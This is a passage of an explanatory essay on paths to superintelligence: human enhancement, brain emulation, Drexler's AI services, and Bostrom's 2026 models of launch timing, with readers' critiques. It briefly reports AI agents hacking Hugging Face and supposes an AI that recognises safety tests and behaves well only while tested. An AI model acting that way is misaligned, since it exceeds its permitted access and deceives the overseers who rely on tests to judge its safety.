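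The children would then have to grow up. A commenter on *New cause area human intelligence amplification* notes that an enhanced child born today would not be an active researcher for 20 to 25 years, or until about 2050. Even an optimist in the discussion of *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence* expects to wait five to eight years for the necessary genetic engineering and then decades for the children to grow up. Funding this work makes more sense if superintelligence is 40 or 50 years away, because getting enhanced researchers ten years sooner could then matter. If it is less than 20 years away, they will arrive too late unless governments stop AI development. Enhancing adults would avoid the wait, but nobody has shown a way to do it with a large effect.

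### Emulated brains

Whole brain emulation would not require waiting for anyone to grow up. Scientists would scan a brain in enough detail to record how its neurons connect, work out how each neuron responds and changes, and run the emulation on a computer. If it worked, they could copy a trusted alignment researcher a thousand times.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers three reasons to think brain emulation would be safer than AI. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary, describes them along with his doubts. First, people understand human behaviour better than that of an artificial mind, but they don't know how an emulation would behave after being modified. Second, an emulation might inherit human values, but humans are often not very nice, and a copy could be accurate enough to do useful work without being accurate enough to preserve the original's conscience.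 Third, emulations might lead to a slower and more manageable transition, but a slower transition would also make it more likely that several competing powers emerge, which Bostrom thinks is bad.

Another risk is that scientists who learn how the brain works could use its principles to build an AI before they can copy a whole person. Bostrom calls this neuromorphic AI and thinks it would probably be more dangerous than either a faithful emulation or an AI that its makers designed to be understood.

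Even if emulations came first and went well, someone would probably still build a superintelligent AI afterwards, so humanity would have to survive two transitions instead of one. Suppose launching AI directly carries a 10 percent risk, the transition to emulations carries a 4 percent risk, and emulated researchers could reduce the later AI risk to 7 percent. The total risk of the emulation route is then 1 − (0.96 × 0.93), or about 10.7 percent, slightly worse than the direct launch. If the emulations could reduce the AI risk to 5 percent, the total would be about 8.8 percent, and the emulation route would be safer. But if there were also a one-in-four chance that the research produced neuromorphic AI first, with a 20 percent risk, the total would rise to about 11.6 percent.

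Bostrom gives several reasons why the AI transition might be safer if brain emulations already existed. They would be fast and numerous, so a new AI would have less of an advantage over them, and if they were smarter than ordinary humans, they might be better at controlling it. The group that developed emulation might also have enough of a lead to build AI without rushing. He concludes that promoting emulation makes more sense for people who are more pessimistic about ordinary humans solving alignment and less worried about neuromorphic AI and a second transition.

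None of this is close to happening. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. Scientists have had a complete wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans* for nearly forty years and still can't emulate it faithfully, though it has only roughly 300 neurons, compared with 86 billion in a human brain. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Bostrom put the chance of human emulation by 2064 at about 50 percent, a figure that *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still cites.

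*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, explains the main obstacles to emulation. Scanning one human brain in a year would take about 16,000 microscopes of a kind no one yet makes in such numbers, and would destroy the brain. Learning is the harder problem, because the connections between neurons change over hours and days, and researchers don't know the rules that govern these changes. Most existing simulations leave the changes out, so they can't form new memories. If the rules in an emulation were slightly wrong, the emulated person might behave as though drunk or insane.

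The memo predicts that AGI will arrive first, probably within ten years. Even with AGI's help, a human emulation would take at least six months to build, and more realistically over a year. Running it would take about 20,000 top-end AI chips and cost around $40,000 an hour. At up to five times human speed, an hour of its thinking would cost 40 to 200 times as much as an hour of a senior professional's time. AI would do most of the same work for far less, so nobody would wait for emulations unless an international moratorium stopped AI from improving. The memo estimates only about a 1 percent chance that the world agrees on a moratorium and also finds emulations useful.

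### Many services instead of one agent

The remaining route, which doesn't need better builders, is to develop a large collection of AI services, each of which does a particular kind of task. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argues that these services could give people what they want from superintelligence without anyone building a superintelligent agent, meaning a single system that pursues broad goals over a long time.

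Drexler doesn't expect this to slow progress. AI would still speed up AI research, but this would happen across a research industry rather than inside one machine that rewrites itself. Some services would design new services, while others would interpret customers' requests, test products or watch for faults after release. A finished service would not need the ability to improve itself, so developers could test a stable version before anyone used it.

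Translation is Drexler's main example. A superhuman translator might need to know a great deal about history, chemistry and human psychology, but its task would still be to turn one text into another and then stop. Training it to be faster and more accurate would focus its knowledge on that task and give it no reason to acquire money or prevent people from switching it off. Drexler thinks engineering could work similarly. A design service could offer several plans with their costs and risks, and people would choose among them. Developers could train it to give good advice without training it to get that advice accepted.

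If Drexler is right, the services could together outperform humans at almost everything, so his proposal is partly another way to build superintelligence. He also thinks the services could make a later general agent less dangerous, because defenders would already have superhuman security services.

He admits that the services would bring plenty of risks. Criminals could use them, and someone could use them to build the agents he wants to avoid. He also saw a need for further study of the conditions under which a collection of services might begin to behave like an agent.

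The industry has followed Drexler's account only in part. Companies still generally train a model, test it and then release it, as he described. But they also sell general models as agents that can work on a long project with little supervision, because customers would often rather hand over a whole project than manage its parts. Drexler saw little incentive to build risky agents that transform themselves, and today's agents mostly don't. They can still be dangerous, as when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face.

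### Whether narrow AI can deliver the benefits

People who favour narrow AI can point to AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. If a few dozen tools like it could speed up medicine, energy and materials science, humanity might get many of the benefits of superintelligence and avoid the main danger. Narrow AI might also help with human enhancement. Yudkowsky and Soares, who want to shut down the frontier AI companies, think AI aimed carefully at biotechnology could help make people smarter.

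The case for general systems is that science doesn't divide neatly into tasks like protein folding. Someone has to decide which question is worth asking, notice that an odd result matters, and change the plan. General models have also achieved some of the most impressive recent results, which would probably have taken longer in a world that allowed only specialised tools.

But "narrow" can refer to what a system knows or to what people let it do. The Riemann proof needed very broad mathematical knowledge, yet it was a bounded task whose answer a computer could check, so it would fit easily among Drexler's services. Developing a drug is harder to fit because it involves years of decisions about experiments, patients and money. Human scientists could make those decisions and use AI for each step. They would work more slowly than an agent that ran the whole project, though the gap would be smaller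 in clinical trials, which take time whoever designs the drug.

Limiting what a system does is also easier to undo than limiting what it knows. Around 2012, in the discussion of Muehlhauser's series *AI Risk and Opportunity*, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed steering developers towards "oracles", which only answer questions. The researcher argued that people could experiment with oracles and might start to take safety seriously while there was still time. Dai objected that once the knowledge spread, someone would fail to contain an oracle or modify it to act by itself. Today a developer can turn a model that answers questions into an agent by giving it tools and letting it run repeatedly. Turning a narrow tool like AlphaFold into an agent would take far more work.

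So a society that wanted only bounded services would have to keep people from turning them into agents, perhaps for decades, and accept slower progress wherever human scientists had to connect the steps. A healthy thirty-year-old might not mind waiting an extra ten years for a treatment, but many people in their eighties would die before it arrived.

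## The case for building it soon because people are dying

If we waited for better researchers or safer methods, many people who are already old or ill would die before superintelligence could save them. In his February 2026 working paper, Bostrom asks which launch date would be best for people alive today. He concludes that they would often do best to accept a high risk of catastrophe to get superintelligence soon.

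Yudkowsky and Soares called their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that one could equally say that everyone dies if nobody builds it, because old age and disease will kill nearly everyone now alive within a few decades. He thinks superintelligence could speed up medicine enough to change this. Doctors might regrow neurons lost to Alzheimer's, destroy every cell of a tumour without harming the patient, and restore old people to youthful health.

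Bostrom compares the choice of whether to build superintelligence to heart surgery. A patient with advanced coronary artery disease may have several months to live. The chance of a fatal heart attack on any one day is small, but it adds up. An operation could kill the patient immediately or give them many more years in better health. Whether to operate, and when, depends on how dangerous the operation is, how much the patient would gain, and whether a more skilful surgeon might be available later. Other writers have compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks this is misleading because it implies that refusing is safe, when a patient who refuses surgery still has heart disease.

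The argument depends on the person-affecting view. According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom's 2014 book noted that this view favours speed because people now alive may die before advanced technology can save them. The 2026 paper tries to work out how much speed and how much risk the view favours.

### When a launch raises life expectancy

The simplest version compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. Without superintelligence, people alive today have about 40 years left on average, since global life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is in the early thirties. After a successful launch, medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy person in their early twenties, so they can expect to live about 1,400 more years. After a failed launch, everyone dies at once.

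If *x* is the chance of failure, the average person can expect (1 − *x*) × 1,400 more years after a launch. This is more than 40 as long as

*x* < 1 − 40/1,400,

or about 97 percent. At a 90 percent risk, for example, a launch gives an average of 140 years, which is three and a half times what people have now. But nobody would actually live 140 years. Nine times in ten everyone would be dead that day, and the average is high only because the tenth outcome is so good.

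The limit depends on how much longer people would live. If success meant 60 more years instead of 1,400, perhaps because ageing turned out to be too hard to cure, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33 percent. It would rise again to 67 percent if each of those 60 years was twice as good as a year now. In general, if *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ are the quality of a year of life before and after, a launch is better than never launching when

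*x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀).

The 97 percent limit applies to the risk that everyone dies, which is lower than the risk of misalignment if a misaligned superintelligence might leave people alive. If a misaligned superintelligence had a 50 percent chance of killing everyone, even certain misalignment would fall well under the limit. Bostrom accepts this implication and writes that, on his assumptions, the highest tolerable chance of misalignment could plausibly be 100 percent.

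A test this permissive can make safety research backfire. Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* warns that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk, because people who care mainly about their own survival should accept bigger gambles than humanity as a whole should. Suppose a developer who follows the simple test holds back because they think a launch would be 98 percent likely to kill everyone. If a new technique reduced that risk to 90 percent, they would launch.

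### How long to wait for a safer launch

Developers don't have to choose between launching today and never launching. They can wait while researchers make the launch safer, just as a patient can wait for a better surgeon. Bostrom calculates the best waiting time from five quantities:

- *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch. An average of 40 remaining years gives 1/40, or 0.025.
- *m*₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, which is 1/1,400, or about 0.0007.
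- *p*₀ is the chance that a launch today would kill everyone.
- *r* is the speed at which safety work shrinks that chance. If the work removes a fraction *g* of the risk each year, *r* = −ln(1 − *g*), so progress of 10 percent a year gives an *r* of about 0.105.
- *t* is the length of the wait in years. After a wait of *t*, the risk has fallen to *p*₀*e*^(−*rt*).

The average remaining life of someone alive today is then

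*E*(*t*) = (1 − *e*^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + *e*^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀*e*^(−*rt*))/*m*₁.

The first term is the ordinary life people get during the wait. The second is the chance of surviving the wait, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times 1,400 years.

The best launch date is the point at which waiting a moment longer stops being worthwhile. Let *p* be the risk at that point. A little more waiting gives people a little more ordinary life, at a rate of one year per year. It also reduces the risk at a rate of *rp*, and every unit of risk removed is worth 1/*m*₁ years. Against this, people die at a rate of *m*₀, and each of them loses a chance of (1 − *p*) at 1/*m*₁ years. The gains and losses are equal when

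1 + *rp*/*m*₁ = *m*₀(1 − *p*)/*m*₁.

Multiplying by *m*₁ and rearranging gives the risk at which to launch:

*p* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*).

The best wait, *t**, is the time the risk takes to fall from *p*₀ to this level:

*t** = (1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)].

If today's risk is already below that level, the formula gives a negative number, and the best choice is to launch immediately.

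Suppose a launch today would have a 50 percent chance of killing everyone, and safety work removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to 0.0243/0.1304, or about 19 percent, which takes about 9.4 years. About a fifth of the people alive today would die during the wait. Even so, the average person's chance of reaching the long life after a successful launch rises from 50 percent to about 64 percent, and their life expectancy rises from 700 years to about 910. The table shows the results for other rates of progress and starting risks.

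| Yearly safety progress | Risk at which to launch | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 5% | 32% | None | 8.8 years | 18.0 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

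The best wait is short when progress is fast, because the risk soon becomes too low for more waiting to help much, and also when progress is very slow, because waiting achieves too little. At 1 percent a year, a ten-year wait would reduce a 50 percent risk only to about 45 percent, while more than a fifth of the people now alive would die. The average chance of a long life for people now alive would fall from 50 percent to about 43 percent. When the risk starts at 50 percent, the best wait is zero if progress is below about 2.3 percent a year. It is longest, at about 9.6 years, when progress is 7 or 8 percent a year.

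This reasoning has a disturbing consequence. If the world plans to wait nine years, and then discovers that its safety research is removing only 1 percent of the risk each year, on this reasoning it should launch at once, with a 50 percent chance of killing everyone. On an impersonal view, it should usually keep waiting.

The rule would not postpone the launch forever, as long as safety research goes to plan. One reader of the paper wondered whether it would, since people alive a year from now will also have about 40 years left. But after a year the risk would be 45 percent instead of 50, and the remaining wait would be a year shorter.

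Other readers thought the figure of 1,400 years was arbitrary, and one claimed that a figure of a million or a billion would justify an immediate launch in nearly every case. Bostrom agreed that he had picked the number mainly as an illustration. But raising it to a billion years of life after success would shorten the wait only from 9.4 years to about 9.1, because a more valuable future is also a stronger reason to make sure the launch succeeds. Lowering it to 60 years would have a larger effect, lengthening the wait to about 19.5 years.

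The assumption about death rates matters more. The formula gives everyone the same chance of dying each year, so an average of 40 remaining years means that 2.5 percent of people die in the first year of waiting. But most deaths happen in old age, and 170,000 deaths a day are only about 0.75 percent of the world's population a year. That rate will rise as the people now alive get older, but it will take decades to reach 2.5 percent. With a death rate of 1 percent, the formula gives a wait of about 17 years instead of 9.4, and a risk at launch of about 8 percent instead of 19. So the formula considerably overstates the deaths from a delay of a decade or two.

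### What moves the date

The simple formula counts every year of life equally, no matter when it comes or how long the person has already lived. Bostrom changes these assumptions one at a time. In the table, the risk starts at 50 percent, and each row adds an assumption to those above it. The waits come from his tables, and the limits come from applying the go/no-go test to the same assumptions.

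| Assumption added | Highest risk at which launching now beats never launching | Wait at 10% safety progress | Wait at 1% safety progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 9.4 years | None |
| Later years count for less, by 3% a year | 44% | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| Life is twice as good after success | 72% | 6.7 years | None |
| Each extra year adds less value | 61% | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

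Discounting means giving less weight to a year of life the further away it is. At 3 percent a year, a year of life a century from now counts for about 5 percent of a year today. The 1,400 years are then worth about 33, and the 40 years people expect without superintelligence are worth 18, so the 97 percent limit falls to 44 percent. The model already accounts for the chance of dying before those years arrive, so the discount reflects only a preference for earlier years over later ones. Someone without that preference should ignore the discount, but someone who has it has a strong reason to wait. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the wait with 1 percent safety progress is 55.7 years.

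If life after a successful launch would be better as well as longer, people have more reason to hurry, but only up to a point. With safety progress of 10 percent a year, making life ten times as good instead of twice as good shortens the optimal wait from 6.7 years to 4.1, and even an infinitely good life would leave a wait of about 3.6 years. However good the outcome, a short delay is still worthwhile if it makes success much more likely.

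Better quality of life after the launch also reverses the effect of discounting. If life then is no better than it is now, raising the discount rate from 1.5 to 5 percent lengthens the wait from 10.4 to 12.5 years. If life is twice as good, the same change shortens the wait from 7.7 to 5.7 years, because an impatient person dislikes postponing the better life.

People seem to value their thousandth year less than their fortieth, and the last row of the table allows for this. As Bostrom points out, few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. He assumes that the value of a life grows as its discounted, quality-adjusted length raised to the power 0.74, a typical figure from research in health economics. Doubling that length makes a life only about 1.67 times as valuable. This assumption lengthens the wait from 6.7 years to 8.4 and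 lowers the risk at launch from about 25 percent to 20.6 percent. A more cautious power of 0.65 gives a wait of 9 years.

Bostrom concludes that even substantial risk aversion doesn't radically change the results. This holds for the waiting times at 10 percent progress or more. At 1 percent progress, however, people in the cautious version still launch after 4.4 years, with a 47.9 percent chance of killing everyone. It is also hard to know whether the 0.74 figure applies here, because researchers estimated it from choices about lifespans of ordinary length, and nobody has had to choose between 40 years of life and a gamble on 1,400.

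### Who has most to gain from speed

The best date differs from person to person. In the simple formula, with a 50 percent risk and 10 percent progress, someone who expects to live another ten years should want to wait about four months, while someone who expects another sixty should want to wait nearly 13 years. People who are poor, ill or miserable also have more reason to accept the gamble than comfortable people, because they have less to lose and more to gain.

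Many moral philosophers think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off, a view called prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that this view favours an earlier launch than his other calculations do, although he doesn't put a number on the difference. It would give more weight to sick and old people, who are least able to wait, and to people in poor countries. Life expectancy at birth can be more than 25 years lower in the poorest countries than in the richest. People in poor countries are younger on average, which narrows the gap in remaining years but doesn't close it.

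Bostrom thinks it is more plausible to judge how well off people are by their total lifespans than by how long they have already lived. On that view, old people are not better off than the young just because they have already had more life. He asks the reader to imagine a ten-year-old and a twenty-year-old with the same genetic disease. Both will die at 30 unless they get a treatment that would let them live to 50, and there is only one dose. Their total lifespans are equal, and it seems wrong to give the dose to the ten-year-old simply because he has lived for less time. In rich countries, comparing total lifespans also tends to favour speed, since the young can expect to benefit from more decades of medical progress and so live longer in total than people who are old now.

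Another view is that a human life is complete after about seventy years, so more years add little. If so, the best launch date would be much later, because a successful launch would be worth less and a failed one would take from young people the years that matter most. Bostrom replies that old age seems unattractive mainly because of illness, loneliness and loss of independence, which a successful launch might end. Many old people value extra time even now. He cites a survey by Tsevat and colleagues (1998) in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

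People also care about their families. A grandmother might accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but they might want an earlier one for hers. Bostrom thinks these wishes roughly cancel out.

All of this assumes that the sick and the poor would get the treatments. One reader asked what would happen if only billionaires did. There are about 3,000 of them, so giving each 1,400 more years would raise the world's average remaining life by about four hours. The argument from the interests of the worst off therefore depends on when superintelligence arrives, who controls it, and what they choose to share.

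### Killing most people to save the rest

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the risk in his models could also stand for the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill. A reader on the forum LessWrong, where Bostrom posted the paper, pointed out that the go/no-go test therefore doesn't distinguish between a 97 percent chance that everyone dies and a plan that certainly kills 97 percent of people so that the other 3 percent can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the plan monstrous, but the gamble is worse for anyone who cares even slightly about future generations, because the plan would leave about 250 million survivors who could have children and rebuild.

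Bostrom answered that the test was meant to show only that life expectancy would rise, not that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. It does not account for how the benefits are distributed or whether extra years lose value. He added that killing a random group of people may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the results are the same. Such a lottery would also leave people with extremely unequal lives, which some people consider bad in itself.

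The reader replied that the more complicated models have the same problem at lower percentages. Even under the simple timing formula, people sometimes launch at a 32 percent risk, for example when the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year. In the version where the deaths are certain, that would mean killing more than two and a half billion people. Bostrom's point about inequality gives a reason to prefer the gamble to that version, but it doesn't show that the gamble is acceptable. His point about killing may even count against him, because a developer who knowingly launches a system with a 32 percent chance of killing everyone is doing more than letting technology advance.

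The same moral distinction came up when readers discussed whether a delay harms anyone. One defender of the paper argued that if a government forces AI companies to stop and a patient then dies of a cancer that AI would have cured, the government has harmed the patient, like someone who stops a surgeon at gunpoint. Another reader thought this went too far. They argued that a scientist who retires a year before they would have found a cure hasn't harmed the patients who die in the meantime, and that most people would blame the disease. The defender also admitted that their case for speed depends largely on the risk being low.

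Bostrom's formula counts a death the same way whatever causes it. But many people think it is worse to kill someone than to fail to save them. They have a reason to be more cautious than his formula implies, because a failed launch of superintelligence would kill people who might otherwise have lived for decades, while a delay would leave people to die of diseases they already faced.

### Wishes that life-years leave out

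Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, objected that people want more than long and pleasant lives. They want their children to be happy, they don't want the world to end, and they may want to live in a world they can understand. He thought the surgery comparison ignored the patient's own wishes and treated the timing of the operation as a decision for a planner who counts life-years.

Bostrom replied that he was working out what the person-affecting view implies, not defending it as correct. He thinks this is worth doing because the view could be one voice in a "moral parliament", in which different moral theories each get some influence over a decision. He agreed that people have the wishes Kulveit described, but said the wish for humanity to survive belongs in a separate analysis of existential risk, which he had meant to include but postponed because the paper was already so long. On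 the wish to understand the world, he said that most people already can't explain how their devices work, and that AI might help by giving better explanations. He also denied that he was saying who should decide, and gave the example of a patient who makes the final choice but still wants someone to work out the odds.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, went further and compared the paper's standpoint to that of someone who wants to avoid death and doesn't care who else dies as a result. He also argued that if earlier generations, who were dying too, had reasoned the same way, they would have staked everything on any small chance of immortality, and humanity might well have gone extinct long ago.

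Bostrom answered that voters and governments usually take an even narrower view, since they care relatively little about people in other countries. He also said that philosophers often work out what a moral theory implies, and that he had done this for the impersonal view in earlier papers. Habryka accepted that such exercises can be valuable but thought the paper often didn't make clear that it was one. For example, it calls surgery the appropriate comparison without adding that this holds only if future generations don't count, since a patient who dies in surgery usually leaves their children alive.

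Another reader rebuilt the simple timing model, found only one misprint in Bostrom's table, and then measured how much this omission matters. The reader supposed that people would give up 10 percent of their own life expectancy to make humanity's future safer. With a starting risk of 20 percent and safety progress of 10 percent a year, the wait rises from 8 months to 11 years. The average person can still expect about 1,000 years of life, down from 1,120, and the risk at launch falls from about 19 percent to about 6 percent. If people would give up half of their life expectancy, every wait in the table is at least 28 years.

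The case for speed has a serious weakness. Near the best date, life expectancy hardly changes from one year to the next, so waiting longer takes fairly little from people now alive and can make extinction much less likely. Someone could give their own generation most of the weight and still want to wait a decade longer than the formula suggests. The main exception is when safety research is making almost no progress, because then waiting does not reduce the risk.

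### Outcomes worse than death

Bostrom's models include three outcomes, in which people live and die as they do now, live for centuries, or all die at once. A LessWrong user called cousin_it argued that they leave out a fourth, in which superintelligence makes life much worse than death. A small group might align the system to its own wishes and keep everyone else in permanent servitude.

Other readers disagreed about how likely this is. One argued that rulers would have no economic use for servants once machines were better at everything, and that mostly selfish rich people might still be generous when it costs them almost nothing. Cousin_it answered that powerful people also enjoy dominating others, and that machines can't replace people for that. Several others thought at least some rulers with absolute power over billions of people would be cruel.

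One reader thought Bostrom had deliberately left out such outcomes, along with aliens and the possibility that the world is a simulation, because he wanted to consider only what most educated people would take seriously. But suffering worse than death already happens, and medicine that could keep people healthy for 1,400 years could also keep prisoners alive that long. A comment in *Nick Bostrom: Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* suggests an example anyone can imagine, in which their political enemies win completely and forever.

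The go/no-go test can include such an outcome. If, to use invented numbers, a launch had a 5 percent chance of leading to lives as bad as the 1,400 good years would be good, the highest acceptable risk of universal death would fall from 97 percent to about 87 percent. If those lives were ten times as bad, it would fall to about 42 percent. So a small chance of a terrible future can matter more than a large change in the chance of extinction. Whether this favours delay depends on whether people would use the extra time to prevent the terrible future. Ten more years of alignment research might increase the danger if it made superintelligence more obedient to its owner and nobody did anything about who that owner would be.

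### What the paper doesn't settle

The paper is narrower than its conclusions can make it sound. It leaves out future generations, digital minds and the interests of other civilisations, among other things, although Bostrom says many of these matter. It treats the launch as a single event and assumes somebody can choose the date. In the version on his website, Bostrom calls it "clear" that people's life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon, but in the LessWrong version he calls this only "plausible". "Plausible" is easier to defend, because the claim depends on how dangerous a launch would be, how much of that danger a delay would remove, and whether people would live much longer afterwards.

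Bostrom advises readers not to focus too much on the exact numbers. He also says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, partly because trying to change the date could have other effects that matter more.

Some critics doubt that readers will remember this. Kulveit expected people to quote the paper as a general argument for going faster, and Bostrom admitted this was plausible. Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, reads the paper as mostly a case for speed, and calls that position abhorrent in the present circumstances. At 58, he would have more to gain than most people from an early success, but he fears AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

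In his practical summary, Bostrom suggests getting quickly to the point where AGI is possible and then being ready to slow down. In a more detailed model, safety research advances fastest just after that point.

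## The case for reaching the capability quickly and then slowing down

Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". People die at roughly the same rate during an early delay as during a late one, so the advice depends on whether a month of delay improves safety more if it comes late than if it comes early.

Before AGI exists, safety researchers can only study weaker systems and guess which of their methods will still work. Once it exists, they can run the real system in a closed environment, raise its abilities gradually while they look for failures, and have it help with the research. Bostrom expects rapid progress at that point, followed by a slowdown as researchers run out of easy problems.

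Amodei (2026) makes a similar argument about today's models in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He thought the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models then couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so using them to study alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can now learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, part of the burst that Bostrom expects after AGI has already begun, and a delay now is worth more than Bostrom assumes.

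### Two phases

In Bostrom's terms, Phase 1 lasts until someone could deploy AGI, and Phase 2 is any deliberate wait after that. He divides Phase 2 into four stages. The last column of the table shows how a 50 percent risk of catastrophe would change under his assumptions.

| Stage of Phase 2 | Length | Share of the remaining risk removed each year | Risk at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.6 months | 70% | 35% |
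| Second | 1 year | 25% | 26% |
| Third | 5 years | 5% or 10% | 20% or 15% |
| Fourth | No limit | 2% | 17% or 13% after ten years |

The first month of the pause would cut the 50 percent risk by nearly 5 percentage points. A month of ordinary safety work, which lowers the risk by 5 percent a year, would cut it by about 0.2 points. But Bostrom chose these rates to illustrate a pattern, and didn't measure them.

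He then calculates the best length for the pause. He keeps the assumptions from the most cautious version of his simpler model: people discount later years by 3 percent a year, life is twice as good after success, and each extra year adds less value. The starting risk in the next table is the risk of launching today, so in the lower rows Phase 1 has already reduced that risk before the pause begins.

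| Years until AGI | Yearly safety progress in Phase 1 and in the third stage | Pause if today's risk is 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 0 | 10% | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 4.1 years | 6.3 years |
| 5 | 5% | 3.6 months | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years |
| 10 | 5% | 1.2 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 20 | 5% | None | 3.6 months | 11.1 months | 1.3 years |
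| 20 | 10% | None | None | 3.6 months | 3.6 months |

Many of the pauses last exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years because a stage ends at each of those points. Progress then slows abruptly, and more waiting is no longer worth the deaths. So the exact lengths mostly reflect where Bostrom drew the boundaries between stages. If the first burst of progress lasted nine months, many of the shortest pauses would be longer.

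The best length for a pause also depends on how many people die during it. Suppose AGI is available now, a launch would carry a 50 percent risk, and third-stage progress is 5 percent a year. If doctors could already reduce everyone's death rate to that of a healthy person in their early twenties, the best pause would last 6.3 years instead of 1.3. With a discount rate of 1.5 percent, it would last 14.9 years. Bostrom thinks death rates are more likely to rise than fall at first, because new treatments need long clinical trials, while AI could soon help someone make a weapon or start a war. If the death rate doubled, the best pause for an 80 percent risk would shrink from 6.3 years to 2.6.

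### When hurrying pays

In another version, decision-makers can also shorten Phase 1, even to nothing, and Bostrom finds that they often should. If AGI is twenty years away, safety progress is 5 percent a year and today's risk is 50 percent, the best plan is to reach AGI immediately and pause for 1.3 years. The launch then comes 18.7 years before AGI would otherwise have existed, or 3.7 years before if AGI is five years away. But if AGI is five years away and today's risk is 80 percent or more, hurrying doesn't bring the best launch date forward, because all the safety work that the extra years allow is needed before launch.

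Hurrying makes the launch much more dangerous. In the twenty-year case, the immediate plan has a 26 percent chance of killing everyone. Letting Phase 1 run its course and then pausing for 11 months reduces that chance to about 10 percent. At Bostrom's death rate of 2.5 percent a year, hurrying still looks worthwhile because the average person alive today has about a 72 percent chance of reaching the long life that follows a successful launch, compared with 53 percent if developers don't hurry.

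That advantage disappears at a death rate of 1 percent a year, which is closer to the real one. The chance of reaching the long life is then about 73 percent under either plan, but hurrying would add 16 percentage points to the risk of extinction. Impatient people might still prefer to hurry to have the benefits sooner.

The calculation also assumes that hurrying does no harm beyond cutting short the safety work of Phase 1. Developers who rushed might understand their system less well, or make their rivals rush too. Someone can therefore accept the argument for a late pause and reject the argument for reaching the capability faster. Bostrom thinks the length of Phase 1 is harder to change than the length of the final pause, since it depends mostly on technical difficulty and on investment driven by competition. A few company leaders or officials might be able to choose the length of the final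 pause, and he thinks small changes to it would matter more.

### Launching on test results

In Bostrom's testing model, unlike the models so far, the decision-makers don't know how dangerous the system is. The starting risk could be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent, and they consider each equally likely. Safety work then reduces the risk through the same four stages. Researchers run a new test each time the risk has fallen by a fifth since the last one. The system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk.

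Suppose AGI is available now. The average of the seven starting risks is 50 percent. Safety work reduces the average to 40 percent by the first test, a little over two months later. If the system passes, the more dangerous possibilities become less likely, and the average falls to about 24 percent. If it fails, the average rises to about 64 percent. The decision-makers then launch or continue to the next test, whichever gives people now alive better prospects.

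The best policy is therefore a rule for what to do after each series of passes and failures, and the launch date depends on the results. With AGI available now and third-stage progress of 5 percent a year, the average wait is 1.4 years if the starting risk was really 1 percent and 8.9 years if it was 99 percent. Decision-makers who knew the risk was 1 percent would launch immediately, so the 1.4-year wait comes entirely from not knowing this.

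Bostrom compares this policy with the best fixed pause for decision-makers who are equally uncertain but run no tests. In the same scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 3.9 years to about 5.1 and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. If third-stage progress is 10 percent, testing shortens the pause from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the risk slightly, from 15.4 to 16.9 percent, because systems that keep passing can launch sooner. Testing makes people better off on average in both cases, by 3.6 and 3.0 percent. The gains are smaller in his other six scenarios.

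These gains are small partly because the tests are rare and crude. With AGI available now and third-stage progress of 5 percent, researchers would run only two tests in the first 1.3 years. A system with a 10 percent risk passes nine times in ten and one with a 20 percent risk eight times in ten, so a pass hardly helps researchers tell them apart. Better tests could be worth much more, especially if they also showed researchers what to fix.

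The model also assumes that a dangerous system doesn't try to pass safety tests. An AI that could recognise a test and behave well during it would pass too often, and each pass would wrongly make people more confident that it was safe. Bostrom points out that even accurate results help only if decision-makers act on them. A company that has promised investors a launch date may be reluctant to postpone the launch because of a failed test.

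### The pacing proposals of 2026

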